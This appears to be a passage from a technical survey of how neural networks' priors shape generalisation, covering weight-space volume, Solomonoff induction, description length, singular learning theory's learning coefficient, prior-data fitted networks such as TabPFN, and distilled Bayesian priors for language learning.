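Scherlis and Belrose tested whether the volume estimates track generalisation by comparing an ordinary image classifier with a poisoned one, trained to do badly on a separate set of images. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, with or without the improved sampling. They measured volume on images outside the poison set, so detecting the difference did not require knowing which images were in that set. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below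 the ordinary network's at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's losses on validation and poison images began to diverge sharply.

The final ordering supports the idea that networks that generalise badly occupy less of weight space. But this evidence is convincing only if the method underestimates both volumes by similar amounts, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how far their estimates are from the true values. They propose checking the estimates against a slower method that samples weights throughout the region. They also suggest measuring the volume of starting weights from which training reaches a given behaviour, which would be almost exactly the probability that SGD produces that behaviour. Comparing that probability with the volume around the trained weights would directly test the volume hypothesis in networks too large for counting.

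## Writing a prior from a measure of complexity

Counting the results of training gives probabilities only for the functions that turn up. To cover the rest we need a formula. The usual starting point is the observation that networks favour simple functions, which becomes

$$P(f) \propto 2^{-K(f)},$$

where $K(f)$ is the complexity of $f$ in bits. Each additional bit halves the probability. The formula is empty until somebody decides how to measure $K$, and each way of measuring it commits its author to different claims about what a network will learn.

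### A prior over programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior based on a computer that runs random programs. The computer $U$ must be universal, meaning it can run any other computer's programs once it has an interpreter for them. We fill its program tape with coin flips and let it run. The prior probability $M(x)$ of a binary sequence $x$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$.

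If some 20-bit program prints $x$, the coin flips will begin with that program about once in a million tries, so it adds about one millionth to $M(x)$. A 30-bit program adds only about a billionth. Sequences with short programs therefore get high probabilities. To predict the next bit, we divide: the probability of a 1 after $x$ is $M(x1)/M(x)$. (Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than one, a relaxation that a later section covers.)

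Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, points out that a uniform prior over programs of a fixed length already favors functions that a shorter program could compute. Suppose all programs have exactly 100 bits and are equally likely. If the first 20 bits are enough to compute some function and the rest have no effect, then $2^{80}$ of the $2^{100}$ programs compute it, a share of $2^{-20}$. Similarly, a function that needs only a few of a network's weights leaves the others free to vary, so it fills a larger volume of weight space.

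Solomonoff's prior is attractive mainly because it comes with a guarantee about its errors. $M$ is a weighted average of all the predictors that programs can implement, so the argument behind Feder and colleagues' bound applies to it. A predictor that gave probability $p$ to what happened has a log loss of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. If one of the predictors in the average has weight $w$, the total log loss of $M$ exceeds that predictor's by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. For a predictor with a 1,000-bit program, this limit is about 1,000 bits, however long the sequence gets.

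### No computer can calculate it

To calculate $M(x)$, we would need to know which programs eventually print $x$. A program that has run for a year without printing anything might still print $x$ tomorrow, and Turing showed that no general method can determine whether a program will ever do so.

Changing the definition wouldn't give us a computable predictor that eventually learns every computable pattern. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by calculating its probabilities for the next bit at each step and choosing a bit to which it gives at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor has a log loss of at least one bit at every step, so it never learns the pattern.

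One can still approximate $M(x)$ from below by running more programs for longer. The prediction $M(x1)/M(x)$ is harder to approximate, because the estimates of the numerator and denominator both keep rising. Sterkenburg explains that the approximations do converge to the right prediction, but a later one can be worse than an earlier one. Anyone using them must therefore decide when to stop. If they use a computable rule to decide, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which it fails.

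### Every prior favours something simple

Complexity also depends on the choice of $U$, which is in effect a choice of programming language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. If computer A can run B's programs with a 1,000-bit interpreter, then no sequence is more than 1,000 bits more complex for A than for B. A difference of 1,000 bits hardly matters for a sequence of a billion bits. But the Boolean functions in the earlier experiments were strings of only 128 bits, and a shift of up to 1,000 bits could completely reverse their ranking by complexity.

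The theorem applies to two computers that we fix in advance. Sterkenburg notes that if we fix a sequence first and then choose the computers, the ratio between the probabilities that two Solomonoff priors assign to the sequence can be anything. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a related result by Leike and Hutter, who showed that a suitable choice of computer can arrange the probabilities of all sequences of a given finite length in any way.

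In fact any prior at all is a simplicity prior in some language. To see this, we can reuse the code from the coding-theorem argument, with words of $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits, rounded up. Take the four one-bit functions from the first section, with their original prior and with the same numbers in reverse:

| Function | Original prior | Code length | Reversed prior | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
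| Always 0 | 0.4 | 2 bits | 0.1 | 4 bits |
| Always 1 | 0.3 | 2 bits | 0.2 | 3 bits |
| Copy the input | 0.2 | 3 bits | 0.3 | 2 bits |
| Flip the input | 0.1 | 4 bits | 0.4 | 2 bits |

A learner with the reversed prior follows Occam's razor as closely as a learner with the original prior, but uses a language in which "flip the input" is simple and "always 0" is complicated. So the claim that networks favour simple functions can be wrong only if someone chooses the language without looking at the networks. The measured bias of untrained networks on Boolean functions meets this condition, because it was measured with Lempel-Ziv compression, which engineers designed for other purposes.

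Sterkenburg also doubts that Solomonoff's theory justifies Occam's razor. The guarantee above holds for any choice of weights, as long as every computable predictor has a positive weight. Giving more weight to short programs affects only which predictors $M$ matches quickly. (Any choice of weights must give most long programs very little, because infinitely many of them share a total weight of one.) The theory therefore gives no separate reason to think simpler explanations are more likely to be true.

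Some researchers treat Solomonoff's prior as a gold standard that practical systems approximate. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal computer and limit on running time. This is a strong objection to claiming that neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction without specifying the computer and the time limit. Specifying them would make the claim testable, because the resulting predictions could then differ from those of a trained network.

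### Complexity relative to what is already known

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning. They instead measure how accessible a piece of information is from an "information vantage point", their term for everything the learner already has. In their example, someone with nothing else needs the full text of *Hamlet*, someone with decompression software needs only a compressed file, and someone who has memorised the play needs only its title.

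A universal computer can be given access to a store of background information $q$, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. The relative prior $M^q(x)$ is the probability that a random program prints $x$ when it can look things up in $q$. The choice of programming language then matters less, because $q$ can contain interpreters for every language we know, and a short program can find and run them.

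The main theorem compares $M^q$ with a predictor that runs some code $p$. Writing $L$ for total log loss on the data $x$, it states that

$$L(M^q, x) - L(p, x) \leq \log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)} + \text{constant},$$

where $M^{p,q}$ can look things up in both $p$ and $q$. The fraction measures how much the code $p$ helps to predict the data for someone who already has $q$. The constant depends only on the universal computer.

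Suppose the data are 1,000 coin flips and somebody has written a predictor that contains all the results. It loses nothing, while $M^q$ loses about 1,000 bits, but the predictor's code also contains 1,000 bits of information about the data. Suppose another predictor contains a million random bits that have nothing to do with the data. An older bound, based on the length of the code, would allow $M^q$ to lose a million bits more than this predictor, whereas the new bound doesn't count those bits. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create information about the data out of nothing, so nobody could have written the first predictor without already knowing something about the coin flips.

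This gives an answer to the puzzle about lines and cubics from the first section. A simple procedure can pick the rule $f_1(x) = x$ as soon as it is given the example that 4 goes to 4. To pick the cubic $f_2$, we need either all three examples or equivalent information built into the procedure beforehand. The theorem shows that no predictor we could realistically have written would do much better than $M^q$, but it doesn't show that $f_1$ is true or that $M^q$ will predict well.

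The relative version has an advantage for describing neural networks because it lets simplicity change as the learner acquires information. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that $q$ might hold common computing operations for an untrained network, and the training data or weights for a pretrained one. But users have to choose $q$ without looking at the behaviour it is meant to explain. Otherwise they could put into $q$ whatever makes that behaviour simple, as in the trick with the reversed table. The theory also assumes unlimited computing time, and $M^q$ remains incomputable because Putnam's argument still applies when the predictor has access to $q$. The theory is therefore better as an ideal to compare networks with than as a way to calculate what a particular network will do.

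### Measuring description length with learning curves

To predict a network's behaviour, one needs a measure of complexity that somebody can actually calculate. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the minimum description length principle. Imagine sending the labels of $N$ training examples to someone who already has the inputs. We first send a model $p$, at a cost of $L(p)$ bits, and then use its predictions to encode the labels. The total length is

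$$L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{1}{p(y_i \mid x_i)}.$$

Choosing the model with the shortest total description is the same as choosing the model with the highest posterior probability under the prior $2^{-L(p)}$. The model's own length is fixed, but the length of the encoded labels grows with the data, so the best model can change as $N$ increases. Suppose a model that uses only colour takes 100 bits to describe and then 0.5 bits per label, while one that uses shape takes 1,100 bits and then 0.3 bits per label. The shape model needs 1,000 more bits at the start but 0.2 fewer per label, so its total becomes shorter after 5,000 examples. A learner that compresses optimally should switch from colour to shape at that point.

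Marty and colleagues tested this with modified MNIST images, where the task was to tell whether a digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour and a watermark in the last column of pixels were also clues to the answer. Both clues depended on which of several artificial environments an image came from, so they could fail in a new one. The researchers controlled how reliable each clue was and how many watermark patterns the network would have to learn.

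They estimated $L(p)$ with prequential coding. To estimate it for a model that uses shape, for example, they shuffled all the other clues so that only shape was informative. They then trained networks on increasing amounts of this data and measured how well each one predicted the next block of labels. The estimate is the total loss above the network's final level. If the final loss is 0.1 bits per label and the loss on the first 1,000 labels averages 0.6 bits, those labels contribute 500 bits. By this measure, a simple model is one that the network learns from few examples.

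The researchers then trained networks on the full data and recorded the amount of data at which the networks switched from one clue to another. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and were close to equal. Networks switched to shape earlier when the colours were noisier, and switched away from shape later when the set of watermarks was larger. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because it includes only models that use one clue at a time.

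More data can therefore make a network less reliable. Up to a point, it moves the network from using colour to using shape, which works in every environment. Beyond that, the network may start using the watermarks to identify the environment, which fails in environments it hasn't seen.

The correlation is impressive, but the description lengths come from the learning curves of the same kind of network whose behaviour they predict. In effect, Marty and colleagues measure how quickly a network learns each clue on its own, then predict which one it relies on when the clues compete. This prediction is useful and could have failed, but it doesn't show that networks favour functions that are simple by some independent standard. Their $L(p)$ is closer to the effective priors of the previous section than to Solomonoff's prior, and pretraining would change it.

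### Free energy and the learning coefficient

In the compression account, each model has a fixed description length. But for a network with continuous weights, this length should grow with the amount of data, because more data make it worthwhile to specify the weights more precisely. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives the rate of growth.

In a region of weight space around a good solution, some share of the weights have an expected loss within $\epsilon$ of the best in that region. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this share falls roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. Halving $\epsilon$ divides the share by about a thousand if $\lambda$ is 10, and by about a trillion if $\lambda$ is 40.

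In an ordinary statistical model where every parameter has its own effect on the predictions, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks are singular, meaning many changes to the weights have little or no effect, so $\lambda$ can be much smaller. Suppose the loss is $a^2 + b^2$ for two weights $a$ and $b$. The weights with loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. If the loss is $a^2b^2$ instead, it is zero whenever either weight is zero, regardless of the other weight, and $\lambda$ is 1/2.

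The evidence for a region is the prior times the likelihood, added up over all the weights in it. The free energy is minus the logarithm of this evidence, so a region with lower free energy has a higher posterior probability. With $n$ examples, weights whose average loss exceeds the best by $1/n$ have a likelihood lower by a factor of about 2.7, and much worse weights hardly count. The share of weights within $1/n$ of the best is about $n^{-\lambda}$, and minus the logarithm of this is $\lambda \log n$. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give the resulting formula as

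$$F_n \approx n\,\ell_n + \lambda \log n,$$

where $\ell_n$ is the average training loss at the region's best point. The logarithm is natural, so losses are in nats. The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than $\log n$.

Suppose solution A has an excess loss of 0.01 nats per example and a learning coefficient of 10, while solution B has no excess loss and a coefficient of 40. Leaving out the loss that both share, the free energies are:

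| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 | 276 | $10^{86}$ to 1 for A |
| 10,000 | 192 | 368 | $10^{77}$ to 1 for A |
| 30,000 | 403 | 412 | 11,000 to 1 for A |
| 32,000 | 424 | 415 | 7,000 to 1 for B |
| 100,000 | 1,115 | 461 | $10^{284}$ to 1 for B |

The odds are even when $n/\log n$ equals the difference in $\lambda$ divided by the difference in loss. Here that ratio is 30/0.01 = 3,000, so $n$ is about 31,000 examples. Near that size, the posterior moves from near certainty in A to near certainty in B as the dataset grows by only a few percent.

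The table makes the crossover look more exact than it would be in practice. If A's predictions are slightly wrong on every example, the difference in total training loss varies by about 25 nats between datasets of this size, which moves the crossover by almost 3,000 examples. The prior density over weights matters less. Making it a million times higher around A adds 13.8 nats to A's advantage and delays the crossover by about 1,500 examples.

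Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see a problem for AI alignment here. Even if the training data makes the intended behaviour the best possible solution, the posterior can concentrate on a simpler approximation with a higher loss when data is limited. Enough data would eventually correct this, but calculating how much from the formula requires estimates of the coefficients and losses of both solutions.

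The prior in this theory is the distribution over weights. The preference for a small $\lambda$ follows from combining that distribution with the parameter-function map and the data. Strictly, $n^{-\lambda}$ is not a prior over solutions, because it gets steeper as data accumulate and $\lambda$ depends on the data distribution.

### What the learning coefficient leaves open

Researchers disagree about what kind of simplicity a small $\lambda$ represents. Daniel Murfet, a co-author of Pepin Lehalleur et al., argues that it is not description length. His example is a computer that sometimes misreads the symbols of its program. The probability of misreading each symbol is a continuous parameter, so a program read without errors is a point in a continuous space and has a learning coefficient. A symbol that affects the output normally adds 1/2 to $\lambda$. If the program still gives the right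 answer after up to $s$ misreadings of a symbol, that symbol adds at most $1/(s+2)$. The loss then rises more slowly as the chance of misreading increases, so more of the surrounding space is nearly optimal.

A longer program can therefore be simpler in this sense than a shorter one. Suppose a program has 100 symbols that each add 1/2, for a total of 50. We add 20 symbols that make the computer run the original program three times and take a majority vote, so that misreading one of the original symbols once doesn't change the answer. If the contributions add up, the total is at most 100 × 1/3 + 20 × 1/2, or about 43. The posterior would favour the longer and slower program, even though both give the same answers. Murfet does not claim that trained networks have this bias towards correcting their own errors, and nobody knows whether they do.

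Joar Skalse, who worked with Mingard on the 2019 study of Boolean functions, makes a different objection. He argues that if a Bayesian learner obeys some version of Occam's razor, the reason must lie in its prior and its parameter-function map, and that we learn little about either from singular learning theory. The theory connects $\lambda$ to posterior probability, but we need further assumptions to turn that connection into a claim about inductive bias.

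If a model has a single weight $w$ and predicts measurements that scatter around $w$, every value of $w$ has a learning coefficient of 1/2. If the model instead predicts values around $5 + w^3$, it can still represent every number, but near $w = 0$ changing the weight barely changes its prediction. The number 5 then has a coefficient of 1/6, while all the others still have 1/2. After a million examples, the penalty $\lambda \log n$ is 2.3 nats if the true value is 5 and 6.9 nats if it is any other number. The theory gives the right penalties, but 5 is "simple" only because of how the model was written.

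Skalse agrees that a low $\lambda$ almost certainly goes with simplicity in real neural networks, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Murfet shows that the coefficient can favour something other than short descriptions, and Skalse would presumably say that this too depends on how the model turns parameters into outputs. His objection seems right about explanation, but the learning coefficient can still be useful for prediction, because researchers can estimate it for a trained network without knowing why the architecture favours some functions over others.

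### Volume in place of program length

Bushnaq connects the two traditions by proving a bound for neural networks that closely resembles Solomonoff's. The learner in his proof averages over all weight settings, like the one in Feder and colleagues' bound, and starts with a uniform distribution over the weights in some finite box. The bound compares this learner with any single setting $w^*$. Over $N$ examples, its expected total loss exceeds that of $w^*$ by at most

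$$C(w^*, \epsilon) + N\epsilon$$

bits. Here $C(w^*, \epsilon)$ is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of the box in which the network's log-probabilities stay within $\epsilon$ of those of $w^*$ on every possible input. It takes the place of program length in Solomonoff's bound, and the proof again ignores all the weights outside this region.

A smaller tolerance $\epsilon$ reduces the second term but shrinks the region, which increases the first term. If $C$ is 10,000 bits at a tolerance of 0.001, then over a million examples the learner's total loss exceeds that of $w^*$ by at most 11,000 bits, or 0.011 bits per example.

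The volume that defines $\lambda$ is similar, but it includes weights whose average loss over the training distribution is close to the best. Bushnaq requires close agreement on every input. This makes the region smaller and the bound weaker, but he needs no assumption about where the inputs come from, whereas singular learning theory normally assumes that they are independent draws from one distribution. For example, his bound still holds if a classifier trained on outdoor photographs of animals starts to receive indoor ones.

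This bound is less reassuring for a network that someone has trained and then deployed. It limits the total loss over the whole sequence but not where the loss falls, so most of the 10,000 bits could fall on the first few thousand indoor photographs. The learner also receives the correct label after every prediction and updates on it, whereas a network with frozen weights does not. And the bound is useful only if some setting of the weights, $w^*$, predicts well on both kinds of photograph.

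Bushnaq then offers two conjectures about how closely the two priors match. The programs in his comparison have limits on time and memory, which makes this version of Solomonoff induction computable. The first conjecture is that a learner that averages over such programs does about as well as one that averages over networks, apart from a penalty for describing the architecture as a program. He guesses that something like this is true, because a computer can simulate a network. The second is that the network learner does about as well as the program learner, apart from a penalty for building a small universal computer out of weights. He thinks this is false for many architectures, such as ones that amount to fitting polynomials. It might hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, but he found the proof harder than he expected.

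If both conjectures held for some architecture, moving from programs to that architecture would be little more than a change of programming language. The architecture would have the same role as $U$ in Solomonoff's prior, and the problem of choosing a language would become that of choosing an architecture.

### Whether gradient descent tracks the learning coefficient

The free-energy formula describes a Bayesian posterior, but ordinary training doesn't sample from one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this but suggest that training for more steps roughly resembles giving a Bayesian learner more data. If so, training should approach solutions with a low $\lambda$ first and move to more complex ones later.

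An experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) fits this pattern. They trained transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the input. The transformers could learn a general solution that works on new problems or memorise the problems in the training set. Training first approached the general solution, which had the lower estimated learning coefficient, and then converged to the memorising one.

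The theory predicts this order, but so do others. For example, networks often learn slow variations before fast ones, and a preference for whatever gradient descent learns quickly could produce the same sequence even if posterior volume played no role. The earlier comparisons with random sampling also give reason for caution about the volume explanation, because on very small training sets gradient descent found solutions that generalised much better than those typical by volume.

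Theorists can model training more closely with Langevin dynamics, which adds white noise to gradient descent. With a penalty on large weights, this process settles into a known distribution with the form of a Bayesian posterior. In *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026) calculate which functions this distribution favours when symmetries make many weight settings give the same function. They weaken the penalty towards zero so that mainly the effect of the symmetries remains.

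The results depend heavily on the architecture. For a network that multiplies its input by two scalar weights, the symmetries produce no preference in this limit. When the two weights are square matrices, the process favours products of low rank, which ignore some directions in the input. In simulations with 4-by-4 matrices, the distributions appeared to approach this prediction rather than the one that omits the symmetry effect. For ReLU networks with certain losses, the process eventually concentrates on networks whose output is almost zero. The researchers call this "heat death", and it shows that a bias towards large volumes can favour functions that are simple but useless.

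These calculations support the idea that noisy training can favour functions with many equivalent weight settings. They don't test the learning coefficient directly, and SGD noise, unlike the noise in Langevin dynamics, is stronger in some directions than in others. A more direct test would estimate the losses and learning coefficients of two competing solutions and use them to predict when a network switches between them. Marty and colleagues did this for description length and dataset size. Carroll and colleagues' result, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe it, supports the order of the solutions but doesn't predict the timing.

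## Treating pretraining data as the prior

The priors described so far apply to a network that learns by changing its weights. Pretrained models can also learn in context, which means they use examples in their input to perform a task while their weights stay fixed. For example, if we give a language model a few English words with their French translations, followed by one more English word, it will usually produce the French for that word. Any prior the model has for such tasks must therefore already be in its weights, and most of it presumably comes from the pretraining data.

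### Why predicting well leads to Bayes' rule

Suppose we pretrain a network to predict coin flips. For each training sequence, we pick one of two coins with equal probability, flip it repeatedly, and give the network only the results. One coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%.

Among the sequences that begin with two heads, 76% continue with a third, because most of them come from the heads-heavy coin. Log loss is lowest when predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, so the best network predicts heads with probability 0.76 after two heads. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Two heads in a row have probability 0.64 with the heads-heavy coin and 0.04 with the other, so the heads-heavy coin has posterior probability 16/17. Averaging the two coins' probabilities of heads, weighted by their posteriors, gives 13/17, or 0.76.

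If we had picked the tails-heavy coin for nine sequences out of ten, the best prediction after two heads would drop to 0.58. The mix of coins in the training data acts as the prior, even if no part of the network stores a probability for each coin.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, prove this in general. Let $\phi$ stand for a task and $p(\phi)$ for the distribution that tasks come from. Each training case consists of a dataset $D$ from one task and a further input $x$ with output $y$. The network sees $D$ and $x$, gives a distribution $q(y \mid x, D)$, and incurs a loss of $-\log q(y \mid x, D)$. For any particular $D$ and $x$, the average loss over the possible outputs splits into two parts:

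$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x, D)\log q(y \mid x, D) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable $y$ really is, and the network can't change it. The KL divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The loss is therefore lowest when

$$q(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{\phi} p(\phi \mid D)\,p(y \mid x, \phi),$$

with an integral in place of the sum if the tasks form a continuum.

The posterior predictive distribution averages the predictions of all tasks, weighting each task by its posterior probability. When a pretrained network computes this distribution, statisticians call the process amortised inference because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the network learns the computationally intensive inference rule once during pretraining and then reuses it.

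The proof concerns the lowest possible loss, which a real network reaches only if some setting of its weights computes the posterior predictive distribution and training finds that setting. The loss also counts each kind of dataset in proportion to how often the prior generates it. If one kind makes up a millionth of the training cases, an extra error of one nat on it raises the average loss by only a millionth of a nat, so the error has little effect on training. Griffiths and colleagues describe a small network, trained to do probabilistic inference, that was much more accurate on the kinds of problem it was trained on than on unfamiliar ones. For datasets that the prior can't generate, the proof doesn't determine the network's predictions.

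### Networks trained on a written prior

The proof also suggests a way to build a learner with whatever prior we want. Müller and colleagues call the result a prior-data fitted network (PFN), and train it as follows:

1. Draw a random task from the prior and generate a dataset from it.
2. Hide the labels of some of the examples.
3. Train a transformer to predict the hidden labels from the remaining examples.
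4. Repeat with a new dataset each time.

The trained network takes a real dataset and the cases we want to predict as input, and produces the predictions in a single pass. The transformer receives no information about the order of the examples, so shuffling them doesn't change the predictions. For numerical outputs, it divides the range into buckets that are equally likely under the prior and gives each bucket a probability.

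Müller and colleagues first tested this on Gaussian processes with a fixed kernel, where the posterior predictive distribution has an exact formula. The PFN's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones in their plots, and its loss stayed close to the optimum for datasets of up to 2,000 examples. They then made the kernel's settings uncertain, which rules out an exact formula. The PFN came closer to the true posterior predictive distribution than two standard approximations, and was more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other. These speedups exclude the time spent training the PFN, which must be trained once for each prior.

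They also used randomly weighted neural networks as the prior, the kind of prior that Mingard and colleagues measured by sampling weights and counting the resulting functions. A PFN therefore gives another way to calculate what an untrained network's prior predicts after conditioning on data, though the networks in these tests were small, with two layers of 5 or 64 units.

The method needs only samples from the prior, so the prior can be any program that generates datasets. Such a prior is explicit in that anyone can read the program, but usually nobody can calculate the probability it gives to a particular function. The program also fixes the likelihood. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the network learns the balance between prior and likelihood from its training tasks, and users cannot adjust it directly afterwards.

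### TabPFN

The most successful PFN is Prior Labs' TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables such as patient records or loan applications. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the first version's prior combined random neural networks with structural causal models, and most later versions use only the causal models. A structural causal model is a set of variables in which each depends on some of the others plus noise, with no circular dependence.

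Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes how the generator builds a table. The generator picks the number of rows and columns and draws a random graph of which variables depend on which. It fills in the variables that depend on nothing else, then calculates the others in order, using randomly chosen functions. Finally, it picks some of the variables as columns and another as the target. Prior Labs trained TabPFN-3 on more than 8 trillion tokens of this synthetic data and no real tables.

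Prior Labs released the latest version, *TabPFN-3.5*, on 14 September 2026. It has 220 million weights and accepts up to a million rows, compared with 1,000 for the original. Prior Labs tested it on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 real datasets. A variant that does extra computation for each prediction ranks first among 89 methods. It beats the best rival pretrained model on 57% of the data splits, and the best method without pretraining on 96%. The standard version takes a fifth of the time of AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many models, and leads it by 130 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three.

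These figures come from the developer, Prior Labs, whose results are less one-sided on harder data. On the BeyondArena benchmark, Prior Labs report that tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still do best on large tables and on test rows from a later period or a new group, such as an unseen hospital. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, on clinical data. TabPFN-3 scored higher on a diabetes dataset (0.842 against 0.828) but lower on two collections of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792).

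Even so, training on random causal graphs prepares a network remarkably well for real tables, so a hand-written prior can evidently capture much of what real tables have in common. The results are weaker evidence that TabPFN performs exact Bayesian inference. By default, TabPFN-3.5 averages eight predictions, each from a differently permuted copy of the dataset. If the prior treats all rows and columns alike, exact inference would give the same prediction for every copy, and averaging would change nothing.

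Prior Labs also use the prior to correct specific weaknesses. TabPFN-2.5 did badly on rapid oscillations, so they improved the oscillating functions in the generator, and TabPFN-3 handles such oscillations well. For version 3.5 they added more tables with many columns and with grouped rows. But they changed the architecture at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of each gain came from the prior. Also, if developers revise a prior after seeing benchmark results, it is no longer independent of the kind of data they test it on.

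### Distilling a prior over languages

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) wanted a network that learns languages from as few examples as a Bayesian model does. They started from Yang and Piantadosi's prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. One such language is the set AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The prior builds rules from a small set of operations, such as joining two patterns or repeating one, and gives higher probability to rules with fewer operations.

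They then sampled languages from this prior and applied the form of meta-learning described in the first section. In each of 25,000 episodes, a copy of the network trained on strings from one language and then predicted new strings from the same language. They used the copy's errors to adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, but they also tried transformers, which acquired the bias less well.

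On the 56 languages that Yang and Piantadosi used, the resulting network needed about as many examples as their Bayesian model. The same network with ordinary random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian model took between one minute and seven days to learn a language, and the network took at most five minutes.

This speed made it possible to try the prior on English. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in the preprint of the same paper, used 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better:

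| Hidden units | Share of the data | Ordinary start | Distilled prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1/32 | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| 1,024 | 1/2 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| 1,024 | All | 19.75 | 19.67 |

The improvement with all the data is tiny, as we'd expect if the data overwhelm the prior. The distilled networks also did better on sentences with deeply nested phrases, which is consistent with the prior having an operation for repeating a pattern. Without the nested sentences, their advantage on one of the grammar tests was only 0.1 percentage points (73.3% against 73.2%).

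*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors..."* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that this procedure does not distil a prior. For Well and colleagues, a prior is a distribution over hypotheses and normally affects the quantity that learning optimises, but McCoy and Griffiths change only the starting weights and then minimise the usual loss. They also criticise the short training, which lasts 6 to 15 passes through the data. A Bayesian learner doesn't get worse when it has more time to compute, but the network overfitted when Well and colleagues continued training it for about 50 passes. Its loss on new strings rose as its loss on the training strings fell.

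One could reply that starting weights and early stopping together act as a prior, as in the special cases in the first section. Well and colleagues answer that researchers have proved this only for settings such as linear regression, and that even if the proofs extended to formal languages, the resulting prior need not match the one McCoy and Griffiths began with. Their first objection depends on a narrow definition of a prior, since an effective prior in the sense used earlier could include the starting weights and the stopping time. But that effective prior would still have to produce the same generalisations as the symbolic prior, and the second experiment by Well and colleagues suggests that it doesn't.

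That experiment used the language of strings with $n$ As followed by $n$ Bs. McCoy and Griffiths had scored their networks on the 25 most frequent strings of each language, and the network is perfect on that measure after 1,000 training strings. Well and colleagues instead checked whether the network predicts the end of the string at the right point for every $n$ up to 1,000. The training strings went up to $n = 16$, and the network was correct up to $n = 38$ but predicted the end too early for larger $n$. With 100,000 training strings, it was correct only up to $n = 45$. Yang and Piantadosi's model finds the rule, so it is correct for every $n$.

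Strings with $n$ above 38 make up only about one in five million in this language, so errors on them barely affect the training loss. This is again the weakness of amortised inference, which imitates the Bayesian model best on the data the network sees most often. The mismatch also extends beyond rare strings. When Well and colleagues weighted strings by their true frequency, the network's loss was 0.306 per symbol, against an optimum of 0.273. They tested one of the 40 networks that McCoy and Griffiths published, but saw no reason to expect different results from the others.

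The PFN and the distilled network therefore have different claims to a Bayesian interpretation. A PFN's loss is lowest when its predictions match the posterior predictive distribution. The distilled network's meta-learning loss is lowest when a short run of gradient descent works as well as possible, and there is no general proof that the resulting predictions also match that distribution.

### Language models and hidden concepts

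All of these methods require somebody to write the prior. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* instead proposes learning a prior over weights from a collection of datasets. A learner still needs some initial bias to learn anything from earlier tasks, as Ebtekar and colleagues showed. Pretraining a language model on internet text may produce a similar learned prior by accident.

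Xie and colleagues (2021) proposed an account of how a network can continue a pattern from examples in its prompt. As *Learning Source Structure* (2026) summarises it, they model pretraining data as a mixture of hidden concepts. The concept behind a text affects what comes next, much as the choice of coin affects every flip, so a network has to infer the concept to predict the next word well. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, and the network can continue their pattern by making the same inference.

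Different predictors can have similar average losses, so we have to compare a particular network with the Bayesian prediction in detail to find out whether it works this way. *Learning Source Structure* sets out a demanding comparison using artificial sources whose prior is fully known. It calculates the Bayesian prediction for each number of tokens seen, then checks whether this accounts for the transformer's loss and for how its predictions respond to controlled changes in the source. We can't do the same for a commercial language model because nobody can write down the distribution of tasks in its pretraining text.

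### The tasks in the data or the tasks behind them

Pretraining data contain a finite number of tasks. A network could treat those tasks as the only possible ones or as a sample from a wider distribution. The proof above shows that the first option, a prior covering only the training tasks, gives the lowest loss on those tasks.

This can be a bad way to generalise. Suppose we give the ideal two-coin network 100 flips of a fair coin. Its prior contains only two biased coins, so it has to attribute the flips to one of them. Each head multiplies the odds of the heads-heavy coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. Unless the flips are split exactly 50–50, which happens 8% of the time, the network gives heads on the next flip a probability of at least 0.76 or at most 0.24.

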